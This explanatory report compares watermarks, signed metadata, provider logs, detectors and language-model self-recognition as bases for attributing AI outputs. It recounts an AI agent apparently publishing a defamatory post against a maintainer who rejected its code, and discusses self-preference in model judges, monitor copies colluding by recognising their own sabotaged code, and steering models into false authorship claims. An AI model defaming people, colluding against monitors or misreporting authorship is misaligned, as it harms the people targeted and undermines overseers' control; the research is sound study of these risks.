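# Model self-recognition versus watermarks and signatures as a basis for accountability for AI outputs

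## What it means to trace an AI output to its source

Attribution is the claim that a given text, image or recording came from a given AI system. A teacher may want to make this claim about an essay, an editor about a photograph, or a private person about an anonymous accusation. The model itself can provide evidence if it can tell from the output alone whether it produced it, an ability researchers call self-recognition. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement can come from a hidden pattern in the text, a signed record attached to the file, or a log kept by the company running the model. Supporters of each kind of evidence hope to base accountability on it. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) treats self-recognition as a precondition of accountability, while European Union law has required companies since August 2026 to mark what their systems generate.

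### One blog post, four questions

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used plotting library for the Python programming language, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act on its own over many steps, and his project required a human who could show an understanding of any new code. A blog post of about 1,100 words then appeared under the agent's name. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) explained that nobody knew whose computer it was running on.

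The case raises four separate questions: whether an AI system was involved, which system it was, who asked it to produce the text, and who is accountable for the result.

The account announced itself as an AI agent, but people sometimes pose as bots. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans in disguise produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a site meant for AI agents, so he looked for evidence that an AI was involved. The account's record on The Shamblog shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the post appearing eight hours in. The prose was full of familiar AI mannerisms. The agent's posts also had straight apostrophes, while a later post by its human operator had the curly ones that a word processor inserts. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that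 there was no agent and a human wrote the piece or manually prompted a chatbot for it.

Even a perfect match between the post and one model would have been of limited help, because it would have led to only one of several suppliers. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. As The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported, the operator had rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

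The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. Outsiders cannot check these claims because they have no record of the messages between operator and agent. More generally, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Owns This Agent?* that there is still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it.

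Even having all those messages would not answer the last question. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary from a Berlin institute for internet research, lists as candidates whoever trained the model, whoever deployed the agent and whoever designed the environment in which it published. It separates responsibility for a particular harmful statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce such statements, and suggests that the second may fit better where no human decided what the agent would write. Choosing between them is a matter of law and policy that analysis of the text cannot settle.

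A sequel to the affair shows that it can be clear who is responsible for an AI output even when it is unclear which model produced it. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh could only guess which chatbot was involved, but that hardly mattered because Ars Technica had put its name and reputation behind the article.

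Attribution can establish at most whether AI was involved and which system it was, not who authored the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its hidden mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. For example, a translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, although every idea in it may be someone else's. Anthropic adds that the mark identifies no user and has no bearing on who is legally responsible for the text.

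### Five ways to attribute an output

The simplest method is to ask the model. Inside Higher Ed reported that in May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at a Texas university, pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written the work. ChatGPT answered that it had, and Mumm told some students that they would fail, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). He later reversed his position. Texas A&M University-Commerce said in a statement that nobody had failed the class over the matter, that several students were in the clear and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. The opposite error happens too. RNZ (2025) carried a report from the news agency AFP that people in the Philippines had asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a former lawmaker, and that the chatbot had failed to identify the picture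 as a fake although it had generated it.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content. A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, "sugary" is not, and ordinarily a random number decides between the likely ones. With a text watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The result reads normally, but anyone who holds the key can check whether the choices in a long passage match the key more often than they would by chance.

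This kind of watermarking works only where the model has a choice between plausible tokens. Entropy measures how much choice it has at each step, and is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible tokens, where *p* is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and the key can have little effect on which is chosen. Computer code and short factual answers usually offer fewer open choices than free prose.

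Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file. The software's maker signs the record with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and the records are publicly known as Content Credentials. The record is easy to lose because it is attached to the content without changing it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways it can be removed. In this report, "mark" refers to both watermarks and signed metadata.

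A provider log is a company's stored record of what its system produced. The company can search the log for a match to a suspicious text. This is the only method that might also lead to a customer's account, though an account doesn't by itself identify a person. A match also shows only that the system returned the text, not who later published it. For MJ Rathbun, each company's log could have held only its own share of the agent's work.

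A post-hoc detector estimates from style or statistics whether an AI wrote a text, without relying on an embedded mark. The most basic version, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it, measures how probable the text is according to a language model and treats high probability as a sign of AI. Commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram use neural networks trained on human and AI writing. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Today's detectors wrongly flag far less human writing. In a test for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026),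 Pangram mislabelled one of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers, although it missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. General-purpose models can also detect AI writing, with near-zero false-positive rates according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). This differs from self-recognition because the model judges whether any AI wrote the text, not whether it did so itself. Error rates also depend on how people interpret a detector's labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT existed, and false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted low-confidence ones. Verdicts of "AI", "mixed" or "human" also don't identify which AI system was used.

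The methods differ in what has to be in place before anyone can use them.

| Method | Does the provider have to cooperate? | Preparation before the output exists? | What a positive result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | No, access to the model is enough | No | The model asked |
| Watermark | Yes, to embed the pattern and normally to check for it | Yes | Systems using that key |
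| Signed metadata | Yes, to sign the file; anyone can then check it | Yes | The tool that signed the file |
| Provider log | Yes, to keep the log and to search it | Yes | A system, possibly an account |
| Post-hoc detector | No | No | AI in general |

A mark has to be added when the text is generated. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, six months after the attack on Shambaugh. If a Claude model wrote that post, no later policy can put a mark in it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the person running it keeps whatever logs there are and can leave out any marking step. For such outputs, an investigator may have only a post-hoc detector and the model's own answer about whether it wrote the text.

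### Counting right and wrong attributions

Two rates describe how accurate an attribution method is. The true-positive rate is the share of the system's outputs that the method attributes to it. The false-positive rate is the share of outputs from other sources that the method wrongly attributes to the system.

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, of which an AI wrote 100. A detector with the rates of OpenAI's 2023 classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about three in four flagged students would be innocent. If an AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector would flag about 3 of those and 89 human essays. A larger share of the flags would be wrong, even with the same error rates, because there would be fewer AI essays to find. With Pangram's rates on scientific abstracts, the school would catch between 55 and 73 of the original 100 AI essays and would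 probably accuse nobody wrongly.

Even a detector that wrongly flags only one in 5,000 human texts as AI output would lead to 2,000 false accusations across ten million such texts. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failure to recognise its own text. Bai and colleagues had ten models judge a pool of texts to which each had contributed a tenth. A model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time but would never identify its own writing. Their design also shows that when the claim is that one particular system produced a text, a false positive can be another system's text as well as a human's. A tool that only separates AI from human writing will routinely attribute other systems'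 text to the system in question.

### What a method has to withstand

The first test of any method is its reliability, meaning its false positive and false negative rates under the conditions in which people will rely on it, including short passages, edited drafts and low-entropy text. Nemecek and colleagues caution that researchers' tests of a published watermarking technique on open-weight models may not show how reliable a company's own version is, because the company may use different settings that outsiders cannot inspect.

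Ordinary error rates apply only when nobody is trying to cheat, so a method must also resist evasion. Removal means changing an output so that its mark can no longer be found. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove its text watermark. Forgery means making an output carry the mark of a system that did not produce it. Removal lets the real source escape blame, while forgery puts the blame on someone else, so the two harm different people. A method can be strong against one and weak against the other. The distinction also applies when there is no mark, since a user might restyle a text until the model that wrote it no longer recognises it, or imitate another model's habits.

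Every method also needs institutions (people, rules and organisations) to embed the marks, guard the keys, run the detectors, settle disputes and check companies' claims. Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims about text watermarks by what is needed to settle them. Anyone can test whether a watermark adds hidden characters. Testing whether it lowers the quality of a company's deployed model requires the company to release matching outputs with and without the watermark. Finding out whether the keys secretly identify customers would require an independent audit, and the bodies to carry one out do not yet exist.

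Institutions have to do more to trace agents like MJ Rathbun than to trace a single text. Participants at a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* called for "responsibility anchors", controls that keep an agent's actions traceable as it moves from one service to another. Shambaugh wants rules on operator liability and on tracing who owns an agent, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. A watermark in the blog post would not have met either demand, because someone would still have had to keep a record connecting the account to a person.

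## Can a model tell whether it wrote a text?

A language model keeps no record of the texts it produces for other people. When someone asks a chatbot whether it wrote an essay, it can only read the essay as it would any other text and judge whether the writing looks like its own, unless the surrounding software shows it an earlier conversation.

### Knowing a name, predicting behaviour and recognising a text

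A model may be able to give its own name correctly without being able to recognise its writing. Companies usually give the models in their chat apps a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message that often includes the model's name. Developers who connect their own software to a model through an API (a programming interface) can leave the system prompt out. The model can then identify itself only from its training, and most of the text it was trained on was written before its release.

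Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" through an API, ten times each. Nine gave the right family name every time, such as Claude or Gemini. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, identified itself as Claude half the time. The models had more trouble with their exact versions. When GPT-5 had to choose a text's author from a list that included "gpt-5", it sometimes rejected that option on the grounds that OpenAI had not yet released such a model. A model could therefore recognise its own style and still name the wrong author.

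Models can also learn to predict their own behaviour. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained models to do this, and the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same behaviour did. This ability might help a model recognise its writing, since it could check whether it would have chosen the same words. But a match would only show that the model could have written the text, because another model might have chosen those words too.

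To recognize its own text, a model has to rule out those other authors. This is different from noticing interference in an ongoing conversation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can report when someone else has written the opening of their reply, but that ability does not help them tell whether they wrote an essay that turns up weeks later.

### The first tests gave conflicting results

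Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. In one test, a model saw two summaries of the same article, one of its own and one by a human or another model, and had to pick its own. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favor an option based on its position. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones, and it reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed.

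The models did worse when they saw one summary at a time. On average, Llama 2 was 72.5% confident that it had written its own summaries and 72.6% confident that it had written the human ones. GPT-4 was much less confident, averaging 3.9% for its own summaries and 19.5% for Llama 2's.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with a version of the security questions that a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers. Many had no correct answer, such as a request to make up three powers for some person or object, so a model might recognise its answer from the kind of choices it tends to make. All ten models then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers excluded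 answers that named a model or company, and collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

Some models scored over 90% on particular questions, often because their answers had a telltale opening, a refusal or unusual formatting, but none recognised itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to choose, and the pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer was better. The researchers concluded that the models were choosing whichever answer they rated best, regardless of who had written it.

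The same habit may explain part of GPT-4's success at recognizing its own summaries. Human judges preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, so a model that always picked the better summary would often have picked GPT-4's.

Laine and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can recognize their own text as part of their Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Results varied between models, but some were clearly above chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

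### Ten models judge a thousand texts

In October 2025, Bai and colleagues addressed the disagreement by testing ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, using 20 prompts on everyday subjects such as renewable energy, remote work and life in a smart city. Every model then judged all 2,000 texts in two separate tasks. It answered yes or no to whether it had generated the text in one task, and picked the author from a list of all ten models in the other.

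The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the yes-or-no question for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. Longer texts contain more clues, which should have made the task easier, but they seem mostly to have strengthened the models' existing biases toward one answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes, while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts. Gemini mostly answered no for short texts and yes for long ones, where its accuracy was only 11.4%.

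When the models had to pick the author of a text, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses about short texts and 97.7% of those about long texts, although these two families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models, depending on the text length, ever named themselves. Giving the models the list of ten candidates in advance made little difference.

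Four of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. In it, the models often ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini above other models and treated good writing as a sign that one of these had written the text. GPT-5 took the phrase "not merely X but Y" in a text by Gemini as a sign of Claude, though Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

### Why accuracy misleads

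An accuracy score mixes two different abilities: claiming one's own texts and disclaiming other people's. Balanced accuracy gives them equal weight. It is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of other texts that the model correctly disclaims:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate)

A model that ignores the text gets 50%, however often it claims to have written it. The table shows both measures for four imaginary models in a test like Bai and colleagues', with 100 texts by the model itself and 900 by others.

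| What the model does | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always says yes | 10% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Says yes to a random half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claims 60 of its own texts and 90 others | 87% | 60% | 10% | 75% |

Only the model in the last row has any ability to recognise its own text, but it is less accurate than a model that always answers no. So a score below 90% does not by itself prove that a model lacks self-recognition.

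Bai and colleagues' F1 scores are better evidence. F1 combines the true-positive rate (also called recall) with precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are right. It is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. The model in the last row of the table has 40% precision and an F1 score of 48%, while one that answers yes every time scores 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%.

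Recall matters because people usually ask about one particular text. A model that always answers "no", or always answers "yes", provides no evidence about whether it wrote that text. ChatGPT's answer to the Texas instructor that it had written his students' work was evidence only if ChatGPT was more likely to answer "yes" for its own writing than for a student's.

### Newer models recognise companies better than themselves

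Barkhordar and Thapa ran a similar test on code in 2026. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote solutions to Python exercises from three collections. Each model then had to classify solutions as its own or another model's. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Even in the best case, the model classified code as its own only about 16 percentage points more often when it had written the code than when another model had.

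Some scores were higher when a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, but length explained most of the results. Claude Haiku picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 83.9% of the time, but over GPT-5's only 31.5% of the time. Its solution was longer than DeepSeek's in 89% of the pairs but longer than GPT-5's in only 33%. Across 14 such match-ups, a model's success rate was strongly correlated with how often its own solution was the longer one (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok's 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time.

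Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other surface features and renamed the variables, without changing what the code did. Ten of the 12 results they retested fell to chance. A classifier they trained for the task could still tell most pairs apart, so the code contained clues to its author that the models failed to use. An earlier version of one test also shows how easily a model can appear to have this skill. The prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

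The newest models are much better at naming the company behind a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026, *Frontier models need only one text*) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. They asked five recent models which AI had written each text, without giving them a list of options. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A year earlier, Bai and colleagues' ten models did little better than chance, although they had the harder task of naming the exact model.

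The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-recognition. Fable 5.2 did no better on texts from Anthropic, its own maker, than on those from OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 74 texts that it had written itself and attributed 62 of them to Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better on the same texts, attributing 71 to Anthropic.

The models still almost never named the exact version when a text came from a recent model. Opus 5.5 got the version wrong for every text by a model released in 2026, including all of its own. Fable 5.2 named the right version for one of 1,792 such texts, but for about 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. Desai and colleagues think that models learn one another's habits from their training data. None of a new model's writing is public when its developers collect that data, so its own writing may be among the least familiar to it.

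False positives were also common. Fable 5.2 attributed many texts from smaller companies to Anthropic, and when it named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time. Based on the published figures, it wrongly attributed about 13% of other companies' texts to Anthropic. Precision would be higher if most of the AI text came from the three largest companies, since the smaller ones supplied 21 of the 34 models in this test. But someone who wants to know whether Claude wrote one anonymous post can't assume the post came from such a mix.

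Two other studies from 2026 offer more support for self-recognition. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Claude had to identify which model had written each political analysis, without any training for the task. It recognised 79.1% of its own texts, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's, and its overall score was far above chance. Some of its advantage on its own texts could come from a habit of naming Claude, because a true-positive rate doesn't show how often Claude wrongly attributed other models' texts to itself.

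*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own summaries and almost ruled out having written human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries produced by its base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant. Asvin G. suggests that the model was recognising text it could have produced. This is a weaker ability than recognising text it did produce, but it would be enough to tell Llama's writing from a human's.

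A user can defeat this kind of recognition with little skill. When G. told Llama to write its summaries as a pirate, ordinary Llama gave only a 5% probability that they were its own. Imitation can cause the opposite error. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit commenters and then asked it who had written the results. For 45% of the 166 people it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the person imitated. The experiment concerned human writers, but a model's style has no secret key to protect it either.

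### Why models fail

Studies disagree partly because their test formats differ. According to Barkhordar and Thapa's summary, St. Amand and colleagues (2026) traced this to whether a model sees one text or several and to models' habit of choosing the better text. With two texts, any difference between them, even length, can produce a high score. Someone with an anonymous post rarely has a second text on the same subject to compare it with, so single-text tests, on which models have generally done worst, are closer to real use.

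Training may also discourage models from claiming authorship. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". The researchers suggest that companies may deliberately suppress self-recognition so that their models do not appear conscious. But caution cannot be the whole explanation. A cautious model that could recognise its own writing would rarely claim a text, but its claims would usually be correct. GPT-4 was very cautious about claiming summaries, yet it rated Llama 2's as more likely to be its own than those it had written. GLM and Gemini claimed authorship far too often.

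A third explanation is that models learn from one another. The web now contains a lot of AI writing, and some companies deliberately train their models on a competitor's output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu, among others, of distilling Claude. Desai and colleagues found that the three strongest models in their test attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. But Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot.

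This third explanation fits the newest results best. It explains why models confuse particular companies, and their lack of exposure to recent writing explains why they name old versions instead of new ones. It also implies a limit that better reasoning may not overcome. If two models write alike because one learned from the other, a text in their shared style cannot show which one wrote it.

### What it would cost to train the ability in

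Bai and colleagues, who consider self-recognition necessary for accountability, suggest training models on examples of their own output alongside output from others. Panickssery and colleagues had already shown that a similar approach can work. After they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, both models picked out their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The skill carried over from one collection of news articles to another. Both the training and the test used pairs, though, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model can recognize a single text as its own.

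The training also affected how much models favoured their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This matters because developers often use language models to score other models' answers, and a judge that favours its own answers can distort the scores. When the researchers put false names on the summaries in one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, even though the other model had written it. The false names had no clear effect in the other collection. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

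Later work has reduced the estimated size of this bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four prominent studies and allowed for the errors a judge makes when unsure which answer is better. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own output in data on "AI–AI bias", the tendency of models to favour AI writing in general. In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiments, Claude Haiku stopped favouring its own code once the researchers removed the surface features.

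However, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that model judges checking answers against a list of criteria still favoured their own answers more when they recognised them. On a set of programming tasks, the measure of self-preference was 1.88 for recognised answers, where 1 would mean no favouritism. So even if today's models have only a small bias, training them to recognise their own text could make it larger.

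Collusion is a more serious concern. People can supervise an AI system they don't fully trust by having a second copy of the same model check its work for sabotage, but the second copy might let harmful code through if it recognises the work as its own. According to Barkhordar and Thapa, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to recognise its own code could collude effectively in this way, even after the researchers had removed the comments. Without that training, the model was weak at recognising its own code.

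Davidson and colleagues describe a similar danger when copies of one model work for different people. Suppose two copies act as lawyers for opposite sides in a dispute. If one realised it was facing a copy of itself, it could simulate its opponent's next moves or use the opponent's past actions to infer confidential information. It might also treat the other copy more favourably without telling its client.

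A separate classifier can attribute text without giving a model the ability to recognise its own writing. Barkhordar and Thapa cite a study by Bisztray and colleagues (2025) in which a trained classifier identified, with 95% accuracy, which of five models had written a C program. Such a classifier needs examples from every model it must recognise, and it can struggle with unfamiliar kinds of code. But the company that runs it can withhold it from models that judge answers or monitor other copies of themselves, and outsiders can measure its error rates without asking a model about itself.

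## Signs of authorship inside the model

A model that gives poor answers about authorship might still process its own writing differently from other writing. Researchers who have the model's files can look for that difference directly. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict facts about the text from these numbers, such as whether a human wrote it. They can also steer the model's output by adding a chosen list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model runs.

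### Steering a model into a false claim

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small open-weight model texts from four collections, one at a time, and asked whether it had written each one. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery who ran the tests on news summaries.) They measured how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human version, so guessing would score 50%. The chat model scored 57%, 61% and 66% on three collections and close to chance on the fourth, while the base model was at chance on all four. The researchers think the chat model learned its own style during the training that turned it into an assistant.

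The chat model was mostly limited to telling AI writing from human writing. In a test with pairs of texts, it at first also seemed able to tell its own writing from that of other AI models. Most or all of that ability disappeared when the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, but the model could still tell its own texts from human ones.

Ackerman and Panickssery then took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly judged both its own text and the human one. They averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a single vector. At one setting, adding this vector raised the share of other people's texts that the model claimed as its own from about 35% to about 80%. At the most effective settings, adding the vector made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model deny every text, including its own. Removing the vector's contribution reduced claims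 of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests that the model normally relies on the vector when judging authorship.

The effect also appeared in open conversation. When asked who had written a newspaper paragraph about election lawsuits, the ordinary model guessed a journalist, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated its opposite were unpleasant or highly technical, so the vector may track how much a text sounds like a chatbot rather than who wrote it.

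### Who can change the answer

Whoever runs the model can make it claim or deny that it wrote a text, and someone who sees only the chat window cannot tell. Steering the model requires access to its internals, but there are other ways to change its answer.

Further training can change a model's answers about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 examples of making this judgment. In different versions of the experiment, the labels were correct, random or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. These examples were enough to shift the model's answers in the direction the labels implied.

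Changing the system prompt is even easier. G. had Llama 3.1 70B judge summaries while playing various characters. It had a 97% probability of claiming summaries it had written as a dragon when it was playing a pirate, but only a 30% probability of claiming the pirate's summaries when it was playing a dragon. Deployers usually write the system prompt, so they could change the model's answer without modifying the model.

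This seriously weakens the answer as evidence. In a dispute over a harmful text, the provider and the deployer both have an interest in the result and control the model that produces it. An outside investigator would need to run an unaltered copy of the model under known instructions.

### What the activations reveal

Researchers can look for signs of authorship in a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to bring out what they call "implicit territorial awareness", a difference between a model's own text and other text that shows in its activations but not in its answers. They tested three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further) on answers to questions about subjects such as finance, medicine and law. When asked about one text at a time, the models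 averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy.

The method starts with the activations in the model's last layer, which form a vector *h* for each text. From example texts, the researchers found 64 directions that best describe *h* for the model's own writing (*V*ₛ) and 64 for another source's writing (*V*ₒ). For a new text, they measured how much of *h* lies along each set:

*E*ₛ = ‖*V*ₛᵀ*h*‖ and *E*ₒ = ‖*V*ₒᵀ*h*‖

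If *E*ₛ is larger, the method attributes the text to the model. It then adds a large vector to *h* that pushes the model towards the word for that verdict. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for the DeepSeek model.

| Model | Own text or a human's? | Own text or ChatGPT's? | Hardest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5% | 94.3% | 65.7% (Llama) |
| Llama | 67.3% | 76.1% | 60.0% (DeepSeek) |
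| DeepSeek | 98.3% | 95.0% | 72.5% (Llama) |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an ability in the model, but the comparison of *E*ₛ and *E*ₒ determines who wrote the text before the model answers. The last step only makes the model repeat that result, so an investigator could skip it without losing anything. The experiment does show that the activations contain information missing from the models' answers.

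Laubrock found a similar gap in a test of whether models can tell AI writing in general from human writing. The test used German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The scores given here are converted to show how often the AI text was rated as more AI-like when compared with a human text. The typical probe scored about 83% on the chats, 97% on the newspaper articles and over 99% on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near 50% or below it. The post-trained version of Qwen3 scored about 24% on the newspaper articles, so it usually ranked the two texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons.

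Larger commercial models had trouble too. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own. Opus's confidence ratings were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. They ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

However, much of this information is also available without the model. A classifier using only word frequencies scored about 89% on Laubrock's chats, better than the typical probe, and at least 99% on the other two collections. The probes also learned clues specific to one kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to the chats, they tended to rank AI and human messages the wrong way round. An investigator relying on such a probe would need to know that it worked on the kind of text in dispute.

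A probe that seems to detect a model's own writing may be detecting AI writing in general. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate that model's news summaries from human ones, and it was 98.0% accurate. When they replaced Llama's summaries with those of Ministral, a model from another company, the probe classified them as Llama's about as often, and its accuracy was 98.7%.

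The best evidence for a signal specific to one model comes from G. and Lindsey. They had five large models read one another's responses to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. Every model was more certain, on average, when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. Models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no such difference. These results are averages over many tokens and responses, so they don't give an error rate for a single disputed text.

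### Noticing inserted words during a conversation

Models have a different kind of evidence during a conversation. Developers can prefill a model's reply, which means they write the beginning themselves and let the model continue from there. The model's activations from before the reply can show whether the inserted words fit what it was about to write.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model uses its earlier internal activity to judge if it meant to say something. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. In other trials, he added a vector representing "bread" to the activations for the original sentence, before the forced reply. The model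 then became much more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding a different word's vector served as a control, and adding the "bread" vector after the reply did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activity before the reply, not only on the text. Lindsey warns that such abilities are highly unreliable in current models.

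G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to think of a food, the model chooses one before it starts to write. Its stored activations for the user's question reflect that choice, and the model later compares them with the reply to judge whether someone prefilled it. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from a question about haggis, the model could wrongly report that its own answer was a prefill. The same replacement made the model accept a prefilled answer about haggis as its own. This check did not use the difference in certainty that the researchers had found when models read their own text.

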